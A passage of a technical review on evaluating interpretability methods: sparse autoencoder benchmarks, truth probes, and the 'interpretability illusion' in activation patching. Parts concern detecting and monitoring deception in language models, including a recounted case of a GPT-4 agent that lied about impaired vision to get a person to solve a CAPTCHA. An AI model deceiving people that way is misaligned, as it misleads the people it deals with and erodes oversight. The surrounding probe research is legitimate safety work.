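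The team proposed the new weighting while testing its own version of JumpReLU, which adds a penalty on frequently active latents. On the plain average, the JumpReLU variants did slightly worse than rival designs. On the weighted average, the new version tended to beat standard JumpReLU, and at high L0 it became more interpretable as more latents were active, the opposite of the trend in almost every other autoencoder. A change of metric that helps its proposers' own method deserves suspicion, but the argument for this one doesn't depend on the method, since the imaginary autoencoder would be a problem for the plain average whichever design was being tested. The team also published both sets of scores, reported that another design (Gated) seemed best at low L0, and did not claim that the new version was an improvement.

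Smith and colleagues gave several reasons for this restraint. They hadn't tested the new version on steering or probing. Frequent latents might represent something real that nobody has interpreted yet. The penalty might also split one frequent, uninterpretable latent into several less frequent ones that are no clearer, which would improve only the weighted score. A commenter pressed the second reason, and a member of the team agreed that something like it was quite plausible.

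Weighting by frequency also means that a latent for a rare but dangerous behaviour contributes almost nothing to the average, so an autoencoder could lose it without visibly changing the score. The team recommended plotting the weighted score alongside the plain one, which is better than replacing one with the other.

### An audit of the standard benchmark

Chanin checked SAEBench more systematically. He co-wrote it, so he had no obvious reason to make it look bad. He examined six metrics, including automated interpretability, causal editing with RAVEL, and two versions of probing on a few latents. The original version uses 5 datasets, and the newer one is based on Kantamneni and colleagues' 113.

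The remaining two metrics both derive from Marks and his collaborators' work on removing gender bias from a classifier. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts by training a classifier on data where two attributes always coincide, for example where every doctor is male. The benchmark then switches off the N latents most associated with the unwanted attribute, usually 10, and measures how much of the bias this removes. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains classifiers for several related classes, such as professions, and switches off the latents that matter most to one of them. The score is high when this reduces that classifier's accuracy but has little effect on the others.

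Chanin first ran every metric five times on the same autoencoder, changing only the random seed. From the standard deviation s of the five scores he calculated the smallest difference between two autoencoders that a researcher could trust after running each test once:

Δ = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s

The factor 2.78 is the usual value for 95% confidence when only five runs are available to estimate s.

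| Metric | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP with 50 latents, the noise is almost as large as the score. The noise in single-latent probing on 5 datasets is large enough that running the test once on each couldn't distinguish Korznikov and colleagues' trained autoencoder from their frozen decoder. The trained autoencoder scored 0.029 higher on a test of this kind, on the same layer of the same model. Naihin and Stambler's new encoder raised the accuracy of single-latent probes by about 0.14, averaged over three training runs, which is too much for noise of this size to explain.

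Chanin then trained four deliberately different kinds of autoencoder on 1.5 billion tokens and scored them at 28 points during training. A sound metric should generally rise during training, but TPP fell for all four autoencoders with 50 or more latents switched off. SCR at its usual setting of 10 latents fell for two of them, by 0.065 and 0.033 per billion tokens.

The other metrics rose, but many fluctuated from one checkpoint to the next. Chanin compared the spread between the four autoencoders with this fluctuation and found a ratio of about 14 for reconstruction error, between 5 and 7 for probing on 113 datasets, and only 1.8 for automated interpretability. So reconstruction error, the metric that critics wanted to abandon, is the steadiest. This doesn't make it a good guide to concepts, but it helps explain why researchers looking for small improvements kept using it.

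When he compared four autoencoders that differed in just one setting, training each three times, only 7 of the 34 scores he tracked showed a reliable difference. Four of the seven measured basic properties such as reconstruction, two came from probing on 113 datasets, and one came from RAVEL. The average correlation between the metrics' rankings was 0.44 for the very different autoencoders but only 0.08 for the similar ones.

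Kantamneni and colleagues found no significant trend in probing performance across eight successive designs. A metric this noisy can hardly separate similar autoencoders and might miss a small improvement, so their result is stronger evidence against a large gain from newer designs than against a modest one.

### A model whose concepts are known

To test whether the metrics track real quality, Chanin needed autoencoders whose true quality he could calculate, so he used an artificial model that he had built earlier with a colleague. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) defines 16,384 features, each a fixed direction in a 768-dimensional space. To make one artificial activation x, a program picks features at random, about 34 on average, gives each a strength and adds them up, along with a constant vector. Some features tend to occur together, and some form hierarchies in which,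 for example, "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is. An autoencoder receives only x, but researchers know the true features and can compare them with what it learned.

Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on this data, using five designs at seven sparsity levels each. Each autoencoder had 4,096 latents, so at best it could learn the 4,096 most common features. His main measure of true quality pairs each latent with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that match best overall, and averages their cosine similarities. He then ranked the 35 autoencoders by this measure and by each benchmark, and computed Spearman's ρ, which is +1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one reverses the other. As a control, he tested features outside the 4,096, where a good metric should show little correlation because the autoencoders weren't supposed to have learned them.

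| Metric | Latents used | ρ with true quality |
|---|---|---|
| Probing, combinations of learnable features | 16 | +0.87 |
| Probing, combinations of other features (control) | 16 | −0.22 |
| TPP, learnable features | 10 | −0.03 |
| TPP, other features (control) | 10 | +0.42 |
| SCR | 10 | +0.65 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 |

The probing metric behaved as it should. Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) had no relation to quality at its usual setting and correlated better with features that the autoencoders lacked. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) was reasonable with 10 latents, but with more latents it gave better autoencoders lower scores.

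SCR also failed a simpler test. Chanin built an oracle, an artificial autoencoder whose 4,096 latents match the 4,096 most common features, each active exactly when its feature is present. Even at its usual setting, SCR ranked this oracle below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. One possible reason is that a perfect autoencoder keeps the unwanted attribute in a single latent, so switching off ten latents also removes nine that the classifier may need. Whatever the cause, a metric that ranks flawed autoencoders above a perfect one is indefensible, and would be even if autoencoders had always done well on it.

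Chanin recommends dropping SCR and TPP, and considers probing on 113 datasets the most reliable of the six metrics. Designs that researchers promoted mainly on their SCR or TPP scores therefore need new evidence. The original gender bias experiment isn't affected, because the audit covers only the automated version, and in the original, people chose which latents to switch off by interpreting what they represent.

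### Would the oracle fail a probing test?

An oracle can also test the claim that a perfect autoencoder could lose to a dense probe. Chanin plots the oracle's probing scores without giving the numbers, but some of them can be inferred from how he built the tasks. If the task is to detect whether feature 1,347 is active, the oracle has a latent that is active exactly when that feature is, so a probe using only this latent should make almost no errors. Other tasks combine two or three features, such as "both of these" or "either of these", and a probe with 16 latents can include one for each feature.

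The correlations are consistent with this. For probing on combinations of learnable features, ρ was 0.87 among the trained autoencoders and rose to 0.90 when Chanin added the oracle and three deliberately damaged autoencoders. For single features, it rose from 0.49 to 0.58. A low score for the oracle would have lowered both correlations, although the damaged autoencoders could account for some of the rise.

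Probing thus passes a check that SCR failed. These tasks neither support nor refute the idea that probing is unfair to a perfect autoencoder. That argument was about concepts made up of too many features for a sparse probe to use, and Chanin never combined more than three. He also compared autoencoders only with one another. To settle the question, someone would have to define a label that depends on, say, 100 known features and compare how well a sparse probe on the oracle and a dense probe on the activations predict it. The artificial model makes this experiment straightforward.

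The oracle could lose on some of Chanin's tasks. One asks whether features 2,143 and 15,873 are active together. The oracle has no latent for the second, so it can't always answer correctly, whereas a dense probe on x could use the directions of both. The oracle would lose here because its dictionary is incomplete, which would be a fair criticism of a real autoencoder. The DeepMind team had listed missing directions among its possible explanations for the harmful-intent result.

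Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report that sparse autoencoders probe poorly on their artificial data, as they do in language models, and that no autoencoder design came close to a perfect score. The labels in that data are the model's own features, so a mismatch between human and model concepts can't explain the poor results there. At least part of the weakness must come from how autoencoders learn, though the artificial data can't show how large that part is in a real language model.

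They also found that one design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the data better by exploiting slight overlaps between feature directions, without learning the features themselves. It chooses its latents one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. Korznikov and colleagues found a similar gap between reconstruction and feature recovery in a simpler artificial model with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions. When some features were much more common than others, four designs all explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them the most frequent ones.

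### What artificial data can't settle

These results depend on how closely the artificial model resembles a real one. In the artificial model, every feature is a direction and activations are sums of a few features. This is the strong version of the hypothesis, which Sharkey and colleagues say is false for at least some models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call their benchmark a "lower-bound test", since an autoencoder that fails when the assumption holds by construction is unlikely to work in a language model, but one that succeeds might still fail there. A metric that passes might also fail on real models, and Chanin says he can't be certain that any of the metrics is correct for them.

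The results also change with the details of the artificial model. Chanin repeated the audit on three variants, in which features were active more often, less often or with more variable strength. At its usual setting, SCR's correlation with true quality among trained autoencoders ranged from +0.90 in one variant to −0.10 in another. Probing tracked quality more consistently, but its control failed on two of the variants. There, probing scores for features outside the autoencoder correlated with its quality at about 0.7, because a probe could detect those features indirectly through related latents. Each variant had only five trained autoencoders and one set of tasks, so these figures are rough.

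Two groups tested Matryoshka autoencoders on artificial data and reached opposite conclusions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that Matryoshka autoencoders recovered the known features best, despite poor reconstruction, which agrees with their results on language models. Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same artificial data and found that Matryoshka recovered the features worst. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a true feature and its closest latent was 0.309 for Matryoshka and 0.644 for TopK. The two groups used different settings and different measures of recovery, and either difference might explain the disagreement. TopK also recovered 99.9% of the features in the simplest version of Korznikov and colleagues' model, but on real activations its frozen versions remained competitive with the trained one, as they did for the other designs.

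Two of the six metrics can't be tested against known answers in an artificial model. Automated interpretability needs descriptions in words, and an artificial feature has no meaning to describe. RAVEL needs a language model that knows facts about cities, and the artificial model has no output to edit. Researchers can check these two metrics only indirectly, by seeing whether scores stay steady between runs, rise with training, and fall after swapping the autoencoder or the language model for a random one.

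## Truth probes: classification accuracy or causal effect

Truth probes are linear probes that sort true statements from false ones. They are easier to score than sparse autoencoders because researchers can write statements whose truth nobody disputes and count how many a probe sorts correctly. But people have used this accuracy to support two different claims. The monitoring claim is that the probe flags falsehoods reliably enough to be useful, whatever it responds to in the activations. The representation claim is that the model has an internal marker of truth, that the probe's direction is this marker, and that the model uses it to produce its answers. Evidence for the first claim may not support the second, because a probe can pick up information that the model ignores.

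The practical hope behind both claims is to catch a model asserting something it represents as false. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) describes a case, documented by OpenAI, in which a GPT-4 agent got a person to solve a CAPTCHA (a test meant to keep out automated programs) by pretending to have impaired vision. The agent's written reasoning revealed the lie, and a working truth probe would help when there is no such text to read.

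### Early success and the word "not"

*Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) was an early argument that language models have an internal marker of truth. It used TruthfulQA, a benchmark of 817 questions designed to attract common misconceptions, to build 5,918 pairs of a question and a true or false answer. Li and colleagues ran the pairs through LLaMA-7B, an open model from Meta, and trained a separate probe on the output of each attention head. Many probes did no better than chance, but the best classified 83.3% of the validation pairs correctly. Probe accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher than the accuracy of the model's generated answers, and Li and colleagues treated this gap as a measure of what the model "knows" but doesn't generate.

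They also tested whether the directions affected the model's answers. While the model wrote, they shifted the outputs of selected heads along the truthful direction by a fixed multiple of the standard deviation along it. With Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%. Stronger shifts made the answers less helpful, and the gains were smaller on three benchmarks with different kinds of questions.

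The best-known negative result came in the same year. According to Marks and Tegmark, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) found that Azaria and Mitchell's truth probes failed on changes as simple as adding the word "not". Probes that Burns and colleagues had trained without labels had similar trouble. This suggests that the probes had picked up something that merely accompanied truth in their training data. For example, a probe trained on "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Paris is in Japan" could classify both correctly by detecting whether the city and the country often appear together. It would then classify "The city of Paris is not in France" as true.

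Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to its text. It was 0.85 for their statements about cities and −0.63 for the same statements with "not" added. For translations of Spanish words it was 0.95, and for the negated translations −0.89. A probe that had learned to recognise only plausible text, rather than truth, would therefore score very well on the plain statements and worse than guessing on the negated ones.

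Their first remedy was to train probes on statements together with their negations, which cancels out features that correlate with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. This improved accuracy on other data, mostly because the probes classified negated translations better. The direction that separated true from false statements also depended on model size. In LLaMA-2-13B, the directions for "x is larger than y" and "x is smaller than y" were opposite, while in the 70B model they were the same. With both models, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified more than 95% of the translations correctly.

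This part of the reply to Levinstein and Herrmann is convincing because Marks and Tegmark kept the metric that produced the negative result. They changed the training data and the model size, but probes could still have failed on negation.

### Accuracy that the probe supplies itself

A high score can also come from the probe's own learning. A flexible classifier with enough labelled examples may pick up a property that the model never represented. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, describes the check that Hewitt and Liang introduced in 2019 for probes of grammatical properties. They gave the probe a control task with randomly shuffled labels, on which it could succeed only by memorising. They then defined

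selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a small neural network scores 92% on the real labels and 85% on the shuffled ones, while a linear probe scores 88% and 55%. The network is more accurate, but its selectivity, the gap between the two scores, is only 7 points, compared with 33 for the linear probe. Its score is therefore much weaker evidence about the model, which is why researchers often prefer linear probes. Others reply that, with the controls in place, a complex probe gives a fuller estimate of the information present.

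A control task would not have caught the problem with negation. A probe that detects familiar pairings of cities and countries would do badly on shuffled labels, so it would have high selectivity even though it does not detect truth. Selectivity also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Millière cites work by Elazar and colleagues (2021), who removed linguistic properties from a model's activations and found that removing properties that probes could easily decode did not always affect the model's performance much.

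The comparison between probes and the model's own answers raises a related question, since much of the talk of hidden knowledge rests on probes being more accurate. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked at where the advantage came from in two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They asked each model directly, by comparing the probabilities it gave to the possible answers, and compared the results with a linear probe on its final layer. These are the accuracies for GPT-J:

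| Dataset | Direct question | Probe | Weighted average of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes–no questions from web searches) | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK (true and false factual claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

If the models had encoded the truth internally but answered otherwise, the probe should often have been confidently right where the model was confidently wrong. Liu and colleagues called such cases "deception", but said the word did not imply intention. They found a significant number only on CREAK, where the probe also made many mistakes. Most disagreements arose where the probe or the model had low confidence, and much of the probe's advantage came from better calibration, meaning that its confidence more closely matched how often it was right. Each method also did well on some questions where the other did poorly,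 so averaging them helped.

The probe also had an unfair advantage because it learned from many labelled examples, while the model answered without any. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on labelled examples, its direct answers beat the probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, though the probe remained 1.7 points ahead on BoolQ. The study covered small models and used one prompt template per experiment, and the researchers thought better prompts probably existed, especially for CREAK. But it shows that a probe can outscore a model's answers even when the model conceals nothing. Li and colleagues' 40-point gap needs the same caution, since recognising a true answer is usually easier than writing one.

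### Shifting a statement from false to true

Marks and Tegmark also ran a causal test. To find where a model might store the truth of a statement, they gave it two labelled examples, then the false statement that Chicago is in Canada, and asked for a label. They replaced individual activations with those from the same prompt about Toronto, which makes the statement true. The label was affected when they replaced activations at the city's name, at the statement's last word and full stop, or at the point where the model gives its answer. They inferred that the activations at the end of the statement store its truth value, and used these for both probing and intervention.

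They also compared ways of choosing a direction. Logistic regression fits the boundary that best separates true from false statements. Their mass-mean probe instead uses the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, minus that of the false ones, μ⁻.

A small example shows why the two can disagree. Suppose an activation has two coordinates and is the sum of t(1, 0), where t is 1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and f(0.6, 0.8), where f is some unrelated property such as length. The weights w = (1, −0.75) give

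w·x = t + 0.6f − 0.6f = t

so they classify every statement perfectly by cancelling out length. But truth lies along (1, 0), and w points elsewhere. The difference of means is (2, 0), which is the right direction. To make the average false statement look true to the perfect classifier by moving along w, one has to add (1.28, −0.96). This changes t by 2, as intended, but it also lowers f by 1.2. The best direction for telling the classes apart is therefore not the best one for changing truth and nothing else.

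For each probe, Marks and Tegmark scaled the direction θ so that adding it to the average false activation gave the same probe score as the average true activation. They then added θ to the activations at the end of false statements, or subtracted it for true ones, and asked the model to label the statement. All the test statements were translations of Spanish words, on which none of the probes had trained. They recorded PD, the probability of the label TRUE minus that of FALSE, and calculated the normalized indirect effect (NIE):

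NIE = (PD⁻\* − PD⁻) / (PD⁺ − PD⁻)

PD⁻ is the average for false statements, PD⁺ the average for true ones, and PD⁻\* the average for false statements after the shift. If these are −0.8, 0.7 and 0.4, the NIE is 1.2/1.5 = 0.8. A value of 0 means the shift did nothing, and 1 means the model labelled false statements TRUE as confidently as it labels true ones. The formula for turning true statements false is the same, with true and false statements swapped.

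| Training data | Direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | Logistic regression | .13 | .19 | .55 | .99 |
| Cities | Difference of means | .77 | .90 | .58 | .89 |
| Cities and negations | Logistic regression | .33 | .52 | .61 | 1.00 |
| Cities and negations | Difference of means | .85 | .97 | .81 | .95 |
| "Larger than" | Difference of means | .71 | .79 | .67 | 1.01 |
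| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Difference of means | .26 | .53 | .66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | .05 | .08 | .18 | .46 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Difference of means | .70 | .54 | .68 | .27 |

Marks and Tegmark report that logistic regression and difference-of-means probes classified the translations about equally well. In the 13B model, however, the cities direction from logistic regression had only about a fifth of the effect of the difference-of-means direction. In the 70B model, the difference in effect on the same data nearly disappeared, and logistic regression had the larger effect when turning true statements false. Difference of means still had the largest effect in seven of the eight conditions, but the size of its advantage depends on the model and the training data.

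The two metrics also moved in opposite directions. Adding "smaller than" statements to the training data made probes more accurate on the translations. But in the 13B model, it cut the causal effect of the difference-of-means direction from .71 to .26 when the direction was used to make the model treat false statements as true. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

### A direction trained on probable text

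The last two rows of the table test whether the causal effect is related to truth. The "likely" dataset contains 10,000 pieces of non-factual text, each ending with the token LLaMA-13B ranked either first or 100th in probability. A probe trained on this data learns to recognise probable text, without any true or false labels. It classified truth badly, and did worse than chance on datasets where true statements are improbable.

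The difference of means from likely text did well as an intervention on false statements. In the 13B model its effect was .70, close to the .77 from cities. In the 70B model its effect was .68, higher than that of every truth direction Marks and Tegmark tried except the one from cities and negations, which had .81. It was much weaker at making the 70B model treat true statements as false, scoring .27 when most truth directions scored .9 or more.

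Marks and Tegmark describe this direction as a surprisingly good baseline that is still weaker than the truth probes. It is weaker than the best truth directions, but in the 13B model it had more effect than the truth direction from both kinds of number comparison. Marks and Tegmark suggest that it may do well because of the choice of test data. Among the translations, true statements are nearly always the probable ones, so shifting a statement towards "probable" should have a similar effect to shifting it towards "true".

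A stricter experiment would repeat the intervention on negated translations, where true statements tend to be improbable. A truth direction should still make the model label false statements as true there, while a direction for probable text should fail or have the opposite effect. Without that result, the table supports the claim that these directions affect how the model labels statements, but only partly supports the claim that they represent truth. Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that with simple, uncontroversial statements they could not separate truth from related properties such as being commonly believed.

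### Dissociations in 2026

More recent studies have tested whether the directions that accurate probes find affect the model's output. One of them, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), examined Minerva-7B-Instruct, a model trained on roughly equal amounts of Italian and English. It planted a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways, which gave 125 prompts. The model answered 29 of them wrongly, and 18 of these errors came from questions that took the falsehood for granted, such as one asking for the population of London, the capital of France.

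When Davide and Collovà translated the model's middle and later activations into vocabulary, the correct word was still among the ten highest-ranked words for 25 of the 29 errors. At every layer from 19 to 29, they then subtracted the part of each activation that lay along the direction of the planted false word. Two people who didn't know which intervention had produced which text judged that 11 of the 25 answers were now correct and 3 had become worse. Removing a random direction corrected none of the answers.

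Davide and Collovà also trained a linear probe on 640 prompts about 64 other facts to tell false premises from true ones. Its accuracy peaked at 0.77 at layer 10. Removing the probe's direction corrected none of the 25 answers and changed the wording of only 3. They conclude that a concept can be linearly decodable without controlling the model's output.

The conclusion is reasonable in general, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. They removed the probe's direction only in layers 19 to 29, where its accuracy was about 0.61, and not at layer 10, where it was 0.77. The sample is also only 25 prompts, so a result of 0 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 13%, and the interval for the 11 corrections runs from 27% to 63%. Eighteen of the 25 prompts plant the falsehood in the same way, so the results may not apply to other ways of planting it.

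A more basic problem is that success would have been surprising. The probe had learned to recognise false premises. If the model uses this signal to correct users, removing it should make corrections rarer, but the 25 answers were already wrong and contained no corrections to remove. It would be more informative to remove the probe's direction on prompts where the model does correct the falsehood. Davide and Collovà ran such a check for the direction of the correct word, and the right answer disappeared from 99 of 116 responses, but they did not run it for the probe.

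Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a partial effect in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They told the model to answer factual questions deceptively and used a truth probe with an AUROC of 0.98. Fully removing the probe's direction at one layer reversed the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, averaged over five runs of 600 statements each. The direction therefore affected some answers, but most stayed the same without it, even though the probe separated true from false almost perfectly.

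They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the direction into parts. Removing the 16 latents most closely aligned with the probe reversed 6–7% of answers, against under 1% for 16 random latents. Removing 16 latents that ranked high on both alignment with the probe and the sensitivity of the model's output to them reversed about 12%. Choosing latents by their contribution to the probe's score, which also depends on how strongly each one is active, raised this to 17.6%. So information from the probe helped to find latents that affect the model's answers, once the researchers took the latents' activity into account.

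The reversals did not make the model more honest. When Tiwari and colleagues removed the 16 latents that ranked high on both lists, 86 of 800 answers changed from True to False and only 4 changed the other way, and accuracy fell from 0.40 to 0.33. The direction seems to carry evidence for the answer "True", and without it the model answers "False" more often. The study covers one model and mainly one layer. It shows that the probe's direction contributes to the answers, but not that it is the model's marker of truth.

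### What the effect is an effect on

The NIE measures how a model labels a statement when asked to judge it, not what it says when nobody asks for a label. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, measured both in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for deception, awareness that a situation has high stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief). They adapted the NIE by asking the model whether a transcript showed the behaviour. They also had the model write its own replies under the same shift, and another AI system scored these from 1 to 10.

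The two measures often gave conflicting results. On real conversations from outside the training data, a strong push along the high-stakes direction raised the NIE to 1.34, while the score for the model's own replies rose only from 1.67 to 2.38. For sycophancy, one setting gave an NIE of −0.92, the wrong direction, while the replies became extremely sycophantic, with their score rising from about 1 to 9.42. Those replies had also lost much of their coherence. Each score averages only 24 replies, and nobody had checked the AI judge against human raters, so the individual numbers are rough.

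Bajwa and Poesio tested whether logistic regression is best for detecting a behaviour and the difference of means is best for causing it, as earlier work suggested. Measured by the NIE, this pattern held for deception and high stakes but reversed for sycophancy. They suspect the reversal comes partly from the data, because the sycophantic and candid replies differed mainly in their last words, and averaging over the whole reply diluted the difference. They also chose the layers using the difference of means, which slightly favoured that method.

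Li and colleagues' experiment gives more direct evidence about what models say, because they scored the shifted model's answers. But interventions have problems too, since they can push activations into states that the model never reaches by itself.

### Where one claim replaced the other

Testing the monitoring claim requires classification scores on data unlike the training set, including negated statements, along with the false alarm rate and a comparison with asking the model directly. A low NIE doesn't count against a monitor. Testing the representation claim requires an intervention with controls for other properties, such as how probable the text is, because a high AUROC is not enough to show that the model uses a direction.

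Some of the early work moved between these claims without saying so. *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) makes a claim about representation in its title, but its evidence was a classifier's accuracy. Li and colleagues defined what a model "knows" by the accuracy of a probe, although they also supported the idea with an intervention. Marks and Tegmark reported the two metrics separately. Their causal metric favoured their own technique, but logistic regression did better in one condition, and they included the baseline from likely text that most weakens their interpretation.

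The opposite confusion is to judge a probe's value as a detector by its causal effect. When Davide and Collovà discuss auditing models, they count it against the linear probe that removing its direction "moves nothing". For an audit, its detection results are a better reason to doubt it. The probe detected a hidden truth in 18 of the 29 errors, against 25 for their own method, and raised a false alarm on 4 of 20 prompts with true premises.

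After a failed intervention, it is fair to reply that a probe only needs to flag falsehoods, if that was the claim from the start. If the probe was offered as evidence of what the model knows, this reply abandons that claim. The monitoring claim then needs its own test, which is often harder to pass than it looks. Bajwa and Poesio's deception probes scored an AUROC of nearly 1 on familiar data, but the best reached 0.706 on scenarios where a character has a reason to lie. On the same scenarios, a similar probe that other researchers had trained on a 70B model reached 0.964, so larger models may make monitoring easier.

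In Bajwa and Poesio's results, the probe with the larger causal effect was the less accurate classifier on new data. On the unfamiliar conversations about high stakes, the logistic regression probe had an AUROC of 0.774, against 0.737 for the difference of means with the same averaging over tokens, although the difference of means had about four times the causal effect. This doesn't support the expectation that a direction the model uses will be a more reliable monitor on new data than a probe that reads an accidental pattern.

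## Whether causal interventions are a sounder test

Many researchers treat causal effect as a stricter metric than accuracy, because an intervention scores well only if the model's output changes. But intervening puts the model into an altered state, sometimes one that no ordinary input would produce, and the result applies to the ordinary model only if the altered one still works the same way. If it doesn't, a direction can seem important even though the ordinary model never uses it. Intervening on information that the model does use can also leave the output unchanged, because the model holds a second copy elsewhere.

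### A patch through two irrelevant neurons

Researchers use the name activation patching for copying a saved activation from one input into another, as Marks and Tegmark did with Toronto and Chicago. Subspace activation patching replaces only the part of the activation that lies along a chosen direction v, a vector of length 1. If h is the current activation and h′ the saved one, the result is

h_patched = h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

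Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network of three neurons to show how this can mislead. The network multiplies a number x by the input weights (1, 0, 1), which gives the neurons the values (x, 0, x). It then combines them using the output weights (0, 2, 1):

0·x + 2·0 + 1·x = x

The network copies its input through the third neuron. The first neuron varies with the input but has an output weight of 0, so it never affects the output. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

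Suppose the input is 1 and the saved activation comes from an input of 5, so h = (1, 0, 1) and h′ = (5, 0, 5). To patch along (1, 1, 0), first scale it to length 1, which gives v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). Then v·h′ − v·h = 5/√2 − 1/√2 = 4/√2, and multiplying this by v gives (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is

0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5

This is exactly what the network would produce from an input of 5. The same patch works for any pair of inputs.

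| Direction patched | Neuron values afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| First neuron | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second neuron | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| (1, 1, 0) | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

The patch works because the first neuron differs between the inputs and the second affects the output. Someone who looked only at the output could not tell this direction from the third neuron. The warning sign is that the patch sets the second neuron to 2, a value no input produces. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

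The same pattern appeared in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to" with the name that appears only once. Earlier work had found that some attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal the position of the repeated name, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. The layer 8 MLP, a block of 3,072 neurons, contributes almost nothing to this task.

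Makelov and colleagues searched for the position signal with distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction until patching along it changes the output as intended. They searched in the MLP and in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. Their main metric was the fractional fall in D, the log-odds of the right name over the wrong one:

fall = 1 − D_patched / D

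Above 100%, the model on average prefers the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP, fall | MLP, answers flipped | Residual stream, fall | Residual stream, answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Direction from DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of the MLP direction is the part that the layer's output weights map to zero. Removing it eliminated most of the effect. For the residual stream, the team defined the disconnected part as whatever the three main name-copying heads do not read, and removing it made little difference. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a strong effect. A successful patch in that layer therefore doesn't show that the layer has learned anything about the task.

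### The reply and what counts as an explanation

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended DAS, which some of them had developed. They agreed that such directions are probably common, but argued that they are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. They also argued that the check in the last row of the table can reject a good direction. In the three-neuron network, the output weights ignore part of the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), and the remainder is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When Wu and colleagues patched along this remainder, the output was 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would reject the third neuron even though it determines the output.

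However, they left the remainder at its shortened length of about 0.45. Scaled to length 1, as the patching formula requires, the remainder turns the activation into (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output into 5, so nothing is lost. Wu and colleagues note that the original code does rescale and expect this to make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The check still doesn't work here. With one output number, only one direction can matter, so the misleading direction (1, 1, 0) has a remainder that points the same way and passes too. The output of GPT-2's MLP has 768 dimensions, so the check has more directions to distinguish there.

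The two sides also disputed the metric. Wu and colleagues preferred the share of answers flipped, which their group had used since 2020, and regarded a share of 4.2% as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that a model whose probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025 has lost about half its log-odds without changing its answer. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to one signal, so three components that each remove half the log-odds would together change the answer. GPT-2's average log-odds in this task were 3.5, or about 33 to 1, and a fall of 46.7% would leave roughly 6.5 to 1. The model's confidence would really change but few answers would flip, so each metric misses something the other shows.

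Makelov and colleagues gave a stronger example involving facts. They made GPT2-XL say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome by patching along a direction in an MLP layer, and the effect vanished when they removed the disconnected part of that direction. Wu and colleagues objected that each direction had been trained and tested on a single pair of facts, so patching along it might only return the other prompt's answer. Their objection is a good reason not to call such a direction the model's representation of a fact, but it also confirms that a successful patch can be a poor guide to how the model works.

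The two groups disagree about what makes a good explanation. Wu and colleagues treat an explanation as a simpler causal model whose variables correspond to activations. It is good to the extent that changing those activations alters behaviour as the simpler model predicts. On this view, the three-neuron network can be described as computing x − x + x, which copies the input in two ways, and (1, 1, 0) reveals one of them. Makelov and colleagues want to know what the model does on ordinary inputs. They admit they cannot define the true explanation, and that in a rotated version of the three-neuron network (1, 1, 0) would look like the working neuron. But they think it unlikely that nearly every MLP between two communicating components contains signals that exactly cancel each other.

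Both conceptions are coherent, but claims that a model uses a truth direction require the second. Atticus Geiger signed the reply and co-wrote the conference version, which Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) published under the original title, so the two camps overlapped.

### Completeness and selectivity

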